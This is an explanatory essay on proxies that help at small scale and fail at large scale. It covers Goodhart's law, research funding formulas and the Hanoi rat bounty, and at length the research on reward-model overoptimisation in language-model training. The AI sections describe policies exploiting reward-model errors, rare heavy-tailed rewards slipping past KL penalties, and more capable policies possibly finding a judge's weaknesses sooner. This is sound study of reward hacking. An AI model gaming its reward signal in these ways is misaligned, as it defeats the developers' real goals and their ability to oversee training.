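# Proxy incentives that work at small scale and fail at large scale: social media, markets and AI objectives

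## Proxies, goals and four meanings of scale

A proxy is something measurable that people pursue, or build a machine to pursue, in place of what they really want. Schools pursue test scores in place of education, and websites pursue clicks in place of value to their readers. Many proxies work well enough for years. The worrying ones help while a system is small or weak but do harm once it grows. Economists, biologists, management scholars and AI researchers have all described similar patterns, mostly under the name Goodhart's law.

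*Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the example of a university department that wants to do better research and starts counting its publications. At first, the count rises and the research improves. But time is limited and the count doesn't measure how significant or original a paper is, so members stop caring about those qualities and publish many variations of the same paper, which keeps the count rising while the research gets worse.

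The department's goal is good research. A goal is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The publication count is the proxy. It was what Neth calls a locally valid proxy, meaning that near the starting point, raising the proxy also raises the goal. Local validity implies that a few more papers would mean more good research, but it doesn't establish what would happen if the number tripled.

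*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why people can rarely pursue a goal directly. They often cannot observe the goal. They cannot foresee everything an action will lead to. And to choose consistently between options, they need a single scale to rank them on. All three reasons apply to a head of department deciding whom to promote.

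### Goodhart and Kerr

Charles Goodhart's own version of the law was about money. Around 1970 Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) describes what followed in a memoir, *Whither Now?*. The Bank adopted broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, as its main gauge of monetary conditions. In 1971, partly because of the research, it moved away from direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down. Banks competed for deposits by offering higher interest, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, stayed predictable. Other countries had similar trouble, and the measure the central bank had picked almost always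 broke down the worst. Goodhart turned this into a "jocular footnote" at a conference in Australia in 1975. As quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), it says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the line from Goodhart to Strathern through Keith Hoskin. Both versions describe a measure losing its value as a measure, which may or may not leave anyone worse off.

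Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is the university that hopes its professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. Writers on proxies often cite Kerr and Goodhart together, but their cases differ in a way that matters for arguments about growth. Goodhart's relation held until the Bank relied on it for policy, whereas publications were a poor guide to teaching from the start.

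### What "large scale" can mean

People who say that a proxy fails "at scale" may have any of four things in mind.

Scale can mean more optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects for a high proxy score. A department that promotes only the top one percent of its researchers by publication count applies much more pressure than one that promotes the top half, even if the count and the people are the same. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal diverge, and argues that how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy.

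Capability, by contrast, is the range of outcomes a system can bring about. If the department's members learn to cut one study into four papers, they become more capable of raising the count, even if nobody's job depends more on the count than it did last year.

Reach is how much of the surrounding population or market a system affects. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example from wind power. A model of local wind speeds can be reliable for someone putting up a single windmill, but putting up a great many in the same area may change the wind enough to make the model wrong. This can happen even if none of the windmills is better or more carefully placed than the first.

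The last meaning of scale is longer running time with feedback, where a system's actions change the conditions it later works under. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm whose recommendations change its user's tastes. They find that pursuing the measure can come to harm the goal even in this very simple setting. A developer who tested the algorithm on a fixed set of old data would miss this harm, because the data cannot change in response to the recommendations.

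The four need not grow together. A website that shows a billion people posts in chronological order has enormous reach but selects for almost nothing. A laboratory can apply a lot of pressure with no reach by training a program very hard on a test score and never releasing it. A village school can offer the same prize for fifty years, giving its pupils plenty of time to work out how to win it, without getting any bigger. In a successful company, though, all four probably rise together, because a large audience brings in money for better engineers and more computing. That makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them caused the harm.

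Neth gives two separate reasons to worry about proxies in AI. Heavy optimisation pressure makes failure more likely, and deployment across the planet makes a failure more harmful. The greater harm can simply reflect the number of users. If a product makes each user slightly worse off, a thousand times as many users means roughly a thousand times the harm, but the proxy was just as bad when the company had ten customers. Of these two examples, only the windmills show a proxy that works at small scale and fails at large scale, because the later windmills spoil the relation that made the first one a good idea.

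### Slower, flat or falling

As the proxy keeps rising, the goal may rise more slowly, level off or fall. If research is still improving, even if more slowly than the paper count, counting papers is still worthwhile. If research has levelled off, the extra effort is wasted. If research is getting worse, the department should stop counting papers.

Proxy failure here means the last of these, the case in which further pursuit of the proxy lowers the goal. John and colleagues, who proposed the term by analogy with "market failure", use it more widely, for any divergence of the proxy from the goal, complete or partial. That suits their search for a common pattern in brains, firms and peacocks. It is too broad for a claim about harm, because hardly any proxy tracks its goal perfectly, so almost all would count as failing to some degree. Neth uses the term for the narrower case, where the goal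 eventually goes down.

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law draws similar lines. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a "benign" version, which is easy to mistake for something worse. Imagine a university that admits students by an entrance test and keeps raising the pass mark. Among the very best scorers the test may carry almost no information about who is the better student, so that the correlation between score and ability drops towards zero. Yet the average ability of those admitted can go on rising with the pass mark. A vanishing correlation is therefore poor evidence that anything has been lost. (Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong version, by contrast, is more extreme than an ordinary fall: the expected value of the goal heads for its minimum.)

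Even when the goal does fall, it may end up higher than it began. Neth gives a toy example in which the goal is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. If we start with 2 units of each, the total is 4. Happiness can rise to 4 without any loss of beauty, which brings the total to 6. After that, more happiness means less beauty, and pursuing the proxy ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is proxy failure, but the final total of 4.25 is still slightly better than the original 4. If we start with 3 units of each, the total is 6, and pursuing the proxy again ends at about 4.25, well below the start.

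Neth measures two kinds of loss, one against the best achievable result (about 6.6 in this example) and the other against the starting point. The first is a reason to have stopped sooner or chosen a better proxy, but only the second is a reason not to have started at all.

### Four questions to ask of a case

The claim that a proxy worked at small scale and failed at large scale has four parts: the proxy helped at first; the system then grew in at least one of the four ways above; results on the goal got worse; and the growth caused the decline, rather than a fault present from the start.

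Some of the best-known stories about proxies do badly on this test. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Later they paid only for tails, and opened the scheme to the public at one cent a tail. As John and colleagues tell it, people soon seemed to be cutting off tails and letting the rats go, and some bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the number of rats surged. The goal did suffer after the bounty was extended to more people, but there is little sign that the proxy ever helped, because the rats underground had seemed unaffected even as the first dead rats piled up. Opening the scheme to everyone probably worsened a measure that was already bad.

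Australia has tried something close to the publication count on a national scale, and researchers have argued about the third and fourth questions there for two decades. In the 1990s the government began to distribute some research money by a formula that included raw publication counts. Linda Butler reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. In a companion paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler found that Australia's share of the papers in a large citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. Over part of that time, its citation impact fell from sixth place among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. Butler's explanation was that funding depended on the number of publications and few people looked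 at their quality.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output based research funding*, redid the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion, that output and quality had both risen. The timing is also a problem for Butler's argument, because Australia's rank had dropped by 1993 and, by Butler's own account, the first money under the formula went out in the mid-1990s. Butler replied that universities had seen the policy coming and adjusted early. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), which summarises the exchange, reports that she also said Australians had published more in high-impact journals, but that the increase there was slower than in lower-impact ones. If that is right, the average paper may have got worse while the amount of good work grew, so whether the result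 was good depends on whether the goal was more good papers or a high average.

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), a study of regional research output, found that measures of citation impact rose with the number of publications, whereas measures of journal prestige could fall. Norway also paid for publications, but it distinguished between higher and lower tiers of outlet, and according to *Science of science* (2022), a review of research evaluation, its impact did not fall. This suggests that if the Australian scheme did go wrong, it was because it counted publications without regard to quality from the start. The evidence so far clearly shows that pressure to publish grew in Australia, but it is doubtful whether research quality fell, and there is only weak evidence that growth caused any fall.

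Answering the four questions also requires knowing whose goal is at stake. John and colleagues separate the regulator, who has the goal and sets the proxy, from the agents who respond to it. In Hanoi the officials wanted fewer rats, but the scheme worked very well for a resident who had a shed full of rats and wanted the money. Likewise, a university president who cares mostly about income under a funding formula may get exactly what he wants from a large number of thin papers, while the people who have to read them do not. If the goal is the president's, the proxy has not failed, and the readers' complaint is about a conflict of interest. A better measure of research quality would not fix that, since the president has no reason to adopt it. If the goal is the readers', the same result may count as proxy failure. Science as a whole, or a market, may have no single regulator, and John and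 colleagues suggest that the goal there can be a social agreement that changes over time.

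## Stronger selection on the same proxy

If a university department changes only how strictly it promotes people by publication count, the effect on its research depends on how big the count's rare large errors are and whether they fall mainly on bad research.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. A high publication count reflects both good research and luck with journals, so a department that chooses people with the highest counts is partly choosing them for luck. Optimisation pressure alone is enough to cause this, and nobody can avoid it entirely because every inexact proxy contains some noise.

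Extremal failure occurs because very high scores tend to belong to unusual cases, where the old relation between proxy and goal may not hold. Sometimes the proxy was always too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to data that curve only outside the observed range. Sometimes the world works differently beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Both stronger selection pressure and greater capability drive this failure, since a more capable system can reach cases that nobody had seen when they chose the proxy.

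Causal failure happens when someone acts to raise the proxy and the action breaks the proxy's link with the goal. If a teacher drills pupils in exam technique, their marks on one test may predict their marks on another less well. Greater reach can cause this, as with the windmills that change one another's wind, and so can prolonged feedback. Adversarial failure happens when other people or systems with their own goals learn what the proxy is and exploit it. It tends to grow with reach, because more people have something to gain from a high score.

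Noise and extreme cases can do damage even when the candidates stay fixed and only the selection among them gets stricter. This makes their effects easier to calculate than those of causal and adversarial failures, which change the world that the proxy measures.

### Ordinary noise

In a simple model, each candidate has a goal value V and an error E, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proxy score is V + E, and whoever is choosing sees only this sum. Among 100 candidates, the one with the highest score has an expected score of about 3.55 and an expected goal value of about 1.77. Among 10,000 candidates, these rise to about 5.45 and 2.72.

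The goal accounts for exactly half of the proxy score here because V and E have equal variance. In general, with independent normal errors, the goal's share is its own variance divided by the sum of the two variances. The proxy therefore overstates the goal, and the overstatement grows from 1.77 to 2.72 as selection gets stricter. Stricter selection does no harm, because the goal keeps rising too, but the returns diminish. Looking at a hundred times as many candidates adds only 0.95 to the goal.

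This result holds even if the error is correlated with the goal, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate how fast the goal rises with the proxy in that case. The rate is positive whenever the proxy and the goal have a positive covariance, which means the proxy was useful to begin with. Under joint normality, a proxy that helps under weak selection therefore also helps under strong selection, so noise alone does not explain why a good proxy turns bad.

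### Errors with heavy tails

An error has a heavy tail if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than exponentially with size. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is an example. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but far out, an error twice as large is only about eight times rarer.

The table gives the expected goal value of the candidate with the highest proxy score. The goal is standard normal throughout. This heavy-tailed error has a variance of 3, so the table includes a normal error with the same variance for comparison.

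| Candidates | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.93 | 0.16 |

The heavy-tailed proxy does slightly better than the normal one of equal variance when there are ten candidates, but with 10,000 it does hardly better than picking at random, which would give 0.

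Suppose a candidate has a proxy score of 10. If goal and error are both standard normal, a combination of 5 from each is about 70 billion times more likely than 0 from the goal and 10 from the error, because a normal variable almost never reaches 10. With the heavy-tailed error, the second combination is about 20,000 times more likely than the first. Similarly, if clerks at an admissions office occasionally typed an extra zero in a score, the mistakes would have little effect when the office admitted the top half of applicants. But if it admitted only the top scorer out of 10,000, it would usually admit someone whose score was mistyped.

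In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result. If the proxy's error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, then the average goal value among candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold falls back to the average among all candidates as the threshold rises.

The effect of stronger selection depends on whether the goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has the heavier tail, a proxy can become more reliable as selection gets stronger. For example, if a handful of papers are worth thousands of ordinary ones, and the errors in judging them are modest, the papers at the top of the ranking probably belong there. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has an exponential tail, the goal rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger. If the error instead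 has a power-law tail, which is heavier, the goal rises and then drops sharply back to where it would have been without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on the shape of the tails, and when the goal also had a power-law tail, selection became counterproductive only when it was much stricter. Even so, an ordinary correlation is a poor guide to how well a proxy tracks the goal at the extremes.

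### When the goal ends up below its starting point

If the error is independent of the goal, heavy tails in the error can cancel all the gains from selection, but in the limit the goal ends up no worse than it would under a random choice. It can end up worse only if large errors tend to occur with bad outcomes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance whatever the value of the goal, so the usual checks would find nothing unusual about bad outcomes. But the error has a heavier tail when the goal value is lower. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, more of the highest scores come from terrible candidates, and the expected goal value falls towards minus infinity.

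Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example, in which the goal cannot go below zero. Large errors occur mostly when the goal is close to zero, so selecting for a high proxy score pushes the goal towards zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster here when the error's tail is lighter. With a lighter tail, large errors are less likely unless the goal value is very low, so each one is stronger evidence of a bad candidate.

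Something similar could happen with publication counts. Suppose that the only way to publish a hundred papers in a year is to stop checking the results. The count would then overestimate the worst research the most, and promoting the person with the highest count would be worse than choosing someone at random. Whether real proxies have errors like this is an empirical question that the theorems cannot settle.

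### The gold reward model experiment

Researchers can measure this effect in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the developers' goal is answers that people actually prefer. To find where the two diverge, researchers would have to collect new human judgements at every stage of training, which is expensive.

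In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold score.

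They selected for higher scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the smaller reward model selects the one it scores highest, like the choice among candidates above. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, step by step, to increase its scores.

To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. It is zero if the policies are identical. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the starting policy:

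- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α gives the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of whatever eventually lowers the score. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

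The gold score rose and then fell under both methods, while the smaller reward model's own score kept climbing. The proxy stayed the same throughout a run and only the pressure changed, so this is an unusually clear case of a proxy that helps under light pressure and fails under heavy pressure. Normal noise could not have produced the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They did not expect to see adversarial effects, because the policies were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may not hold for policies that can.

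Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The more capable policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner in this experiment, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

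The main weakness of the design is that the gold model takes the place of a person. The model can have faults, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Real overoptimisation could therefore be worse than their curves show.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length cannot be the only feature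 that policies exploit.

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either log M or the permitted KL divergence, whichever was smaller.

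Growth this slow means that doubling the gain by adding data alone would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The right amount of optimisation pressure also depends on the data. A developer with few comparisons should stop early, and one with ten times as many should optimise only a little more. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Aouad and colleagues derive their law from a model much like the worked example above, in which someone picks among independent normal draws using imperfect comparisons.

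*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses language models as judges that read two stories and pick the better one. Some judges give only a verdict, and others write out their reasoning first. The gold judge was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. Among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. We would expect these results if a judge's overall accuracy matters less than the errors a policy can find and exploit. But the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference between their policies.

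Gao's finding about policy size held only in part. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better at every size. With reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked highest but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the next largest. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses faster. But Raychev and colleagues timed the peaks in training steps and Gao and colleagues in KL divergence, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

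Raychev and colleagues also found that optimisation pressure can be too weak. When they weakened the penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is calculated from head-to-head contests, as in chess. Their runs may have ended before the decline. Still, a developer who had set a strong penalty for fear of overoptimisation would have given up most of the available improvement.

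The gold judge's ratings may be unreliable here. In one setting, 94% of the sampled stories from a highly rated policy opened with the same line. A different judge, comparing a small sample of outputs, preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The experiment supports the claim that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how reliable it will be once a policy is trained to score well with it. It is much weaker evidence about which policy people would prefer.

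### Penalties for leaving a base policy

To limit optimization pressure, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with the policy's KL divergence from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. It is meant to keep the policy producing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is reliable.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It made the policy settle sooner, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without it. They caution that this result could depend on their settings. A developer can use the penalty without a formula for the goal, but to choose its size well, they must know roughly where the goal peaks, which means measuring the goal at least occasionally.

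Kwa and colleagues found that this remedy can fail when the reward has a heavy tail, because a policy can then get an enormous average reward while staying extremely close to the base policy. Suppose the policy behaves exactly as before, except that one answer in a million now scores a billion. The average reward rises by about a thousand. With a tail like the heavy one in the table, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.00005, so even a strict limit would allow the change. The goal may not improve at all. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, however, relaxing the penalty lets the goal rise without limit.

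Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for nonsense strings found some that one model scored highly, but the language model was so unlikely to write them that exploiting them would have required a lot of KL divergence for a tiny gain. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they do not show that the errors were independent of the goal, and the researchers think the errors probably are not.

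*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a different penalty, with a guarantee. It starts from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. In one test, a few automated cars help to steady the traffic around them. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short total commute, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. When training maximised average speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

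The guarantee comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part that does not. Under the base policy, the leftover has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. Under any new policy, the average of the leftover can rise by at most this standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between policies. If the average of the proxy rises by more than that, the average true reward must have risen too.

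Chi-squared divergence penalizes a policy much more heavily for making very rare events more common. The one-in-a-million trick that added 0.00005 to KL divergence would add around a million billion to chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the policies end up in each situation, not only which actions they choose, because a slight change in steering can take a car somewhere entirely new. In their four test settings, which also included pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a language model, this kind of penalty prevented the decline while still letting the true reward improve.

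But the developer must know r to set the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, sets the strength of the penalty at σ√(1 − r²), which is 0.87σ for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44σ for 0.9 and still 0.14σ for 0.99. A developer who overestimates the correlation will set the penalty too low and lose the guarantee. Estimating the correlation requires trustworthy scores on the goal for some examples of the base policy's behaviour, but not for any of the new policy's.

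### Knowing when to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied early stopping in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They trained agents on proxy rewards at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. The proxies were random mixtures of rewards, so this figure is weak evidence of how often proxies fail outside the simulations, but it does show that more pressure does not automatically make a proxy fail.

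They explain this geometrically. Each possible policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and its position depends on how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction, and a policy earns more of it by moving further that way. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. The policy then slides along that face, and each further face turns it again. At first the path also leads towards the true reward, if the two directions are reasonably close, but after enough turns it may lead away.

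This suggests a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. As long as the path makes an angle of less than 90° − θ with the proxy, the true reward must still be rising. Training should stop when the path turns past that limit. The rule provably avoids the decline in true reward, but it often stops training too soon because it has to allow for every possible true reward within θ of the proxy. In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

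The rule requires only a limit on the angle, which is far less information than a full description of the goal. But nobody can work out even that limit from the proxy alone. The proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, because developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. They also regard an eventual fall in the developers' real goal, possibly without bound, as the plausible default under strong optimisation. The evidence above supports the first claim better than the second. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for different reward models only because they had a gold score, and developers who cannot measure their goal would find this much harder. Such a fall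 requires errors that have heavy tails or that get worse in the regions selection leads to, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Developers can look for errors of the second kind by having people judge new answers during training. If the reward model's score is still climbing but people have stopped preferring the new answers, more optimisation against that reward model is unlikely to help.

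## More capable systems and the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail even when people measure it perfectly. The department that tries to raise its publication count could count every paper correctly and still produce worse research. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of this kind of failure. In the model, a person gives a robot an incomplete list of what matters, and the robot changes the world to do as well as possible on that list.

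### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the person values. More of any feature is better, and each has a minimum value. The proxy depends on only some of these features. Every feature uses resources, and the total used must stay within a fixed limit. The robot can move through any sequence of states that stays within this limit and ends with the proxy as high as possible.

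Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at some state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Suppose the robot has settled while an omitted feature, such as the originality of papers, is still above its minimum. Reducing originality slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free resources that the robot could use to produce more papers, which would raise the proxy. The robot therefore cannot have settled there.

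The robot can reduce originality without aiming to, or even having any information about it. But the proof requires every feature to compete for the same resources, and the features most at risk are those that get in the way of the proxy. The theorem doesn't cover clear writing if it helps papers get into journals. A department that maximises its paper count then has good reason to keep writing clearly, even if nobody measures clarity.

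Neth points out that the proof also works for a proxy that merely correlates with the goal. Suppose someone wants x but maximises y because the two have usually gone together. If x and y use the same resources, maximising y will push x to its minimum. This is one explanation of why correlations often vanish under optimisation pressure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, meaningful interactions, diverse content and the well-being of the community, and their goal is to maximize the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the model caps the sum of the four squares at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and meaningful interactions as their proxy.

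If no feature can fall below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 units of each. Maximising the sum of revenue and meaningful interactions gives about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. A site that began with 3 units of each proxy feature and 6 units of each omitted one would fall from 18 to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two features the proxy contained. The numbers in the website example are invented, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it on a real website.

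### When the goal ends below its starting point

Neth's example of happiness and beauty helps show why the gains turn into losses. The proxy is happiness alone, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, where x and y are the units of happiness and beauty. The table starts with 3 units of each and shows what happens as happiness increases.

| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Total | Happiness gained for the last unit of beauty |
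|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 | – |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | free |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 | 0.42 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 0.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.08 |

At first there are unused resources, so happiness rises without reducing beauty. After that, each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The proxy counts only happiness, so giving up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness still counts as progress. The path that starts with 2 units of each joins the table at the third row, so it also ends at 4.25, slightly above its original total of 4.

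Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied when an incomplete proxy is sure to leave people worse off. Their result uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness: for any level of the goal, the states that are within the budget and reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction will eventually exceed the budget or fall below that level. If Compactness holds and the minimum value of an omitted feature is low enough, pursuing any incomplete proxy will push the goal below any given level.

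Neth objects that the floors may not be low enough to produce a disaster. In the example, beauty has a floor of 0, and happiness can never exceed about 4.32, however much beauty people give up. Someone who began with 2 units of each therefore ends up better off, with a total of about 4.32 instead of 4. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7, a disaster from either start.

Compactness also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth finds this restriction implausible, because proxies can clearly fail even if there is a worst possible outcome. If we convert the total in the example to a score between 0 and 1, compactness no longer holds. But maximising happiness still leads to a state with no beauty, and if we start with 3 units of each, the score still falls.

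Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are today.

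In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starts because the best state has about 3.3 units of each feature. Actual Balance holds only for the start with 3 units of each, because the total without any beauty cannot exceed 4.25, which is less than that start's total of 6 but more than the other start's total of 4.

Neth's conditions also require less structure in the goal. Compactness needs a numerical scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only a specification of which states are best.

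However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that an omitted feature will end at its floor, the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. The hard part is finding out whether that is true of a real proxy. It seems likely for a department whose research would lose all its significance, since no number of insignificant papers could make up for that. It is much less likely if the proxy omits only things people value slightly.

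Greater capability may even make Actual Balance fail. Suppose a more capable system raises the budget in the example from 20 to 100. Maximising happiness alone now produces about 6.6 units of happiness and no beauty, which is better than the original 3 units of each. The best possible total has risen from 6.6 to 11.3, so maximising the proxy forgoes a larger gain, but people are still better off than when they started. Whether greater capability does harm in this model depends on whether the system gets better at producing everything or only at trading away what the proxy omits.

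All these results describe the end of the process but not its speed. A system might strip away an omitted feature within a week, or it might never come close. Neth acknowledges that estimating the speed would require further assumptions about how the optimiser moves. Actual Balance is also compatible with a goal that falls from the first step. The theorems therefore explain why a proxy can fail in the long run, but we need separate evidence that it ever helped.

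### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by describing the goal in more detail, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much detail a very capable agent would need. The paper studies objectives that score only outcomes, whatever actions led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

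They compare this agent with an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by a neural network with random settings would probably fall over and lie on the floor, useless but harmless. The contemporary value is the best expected result that any uninformed policy can achieve, and it represents how things stand before anyone deploys the AI.

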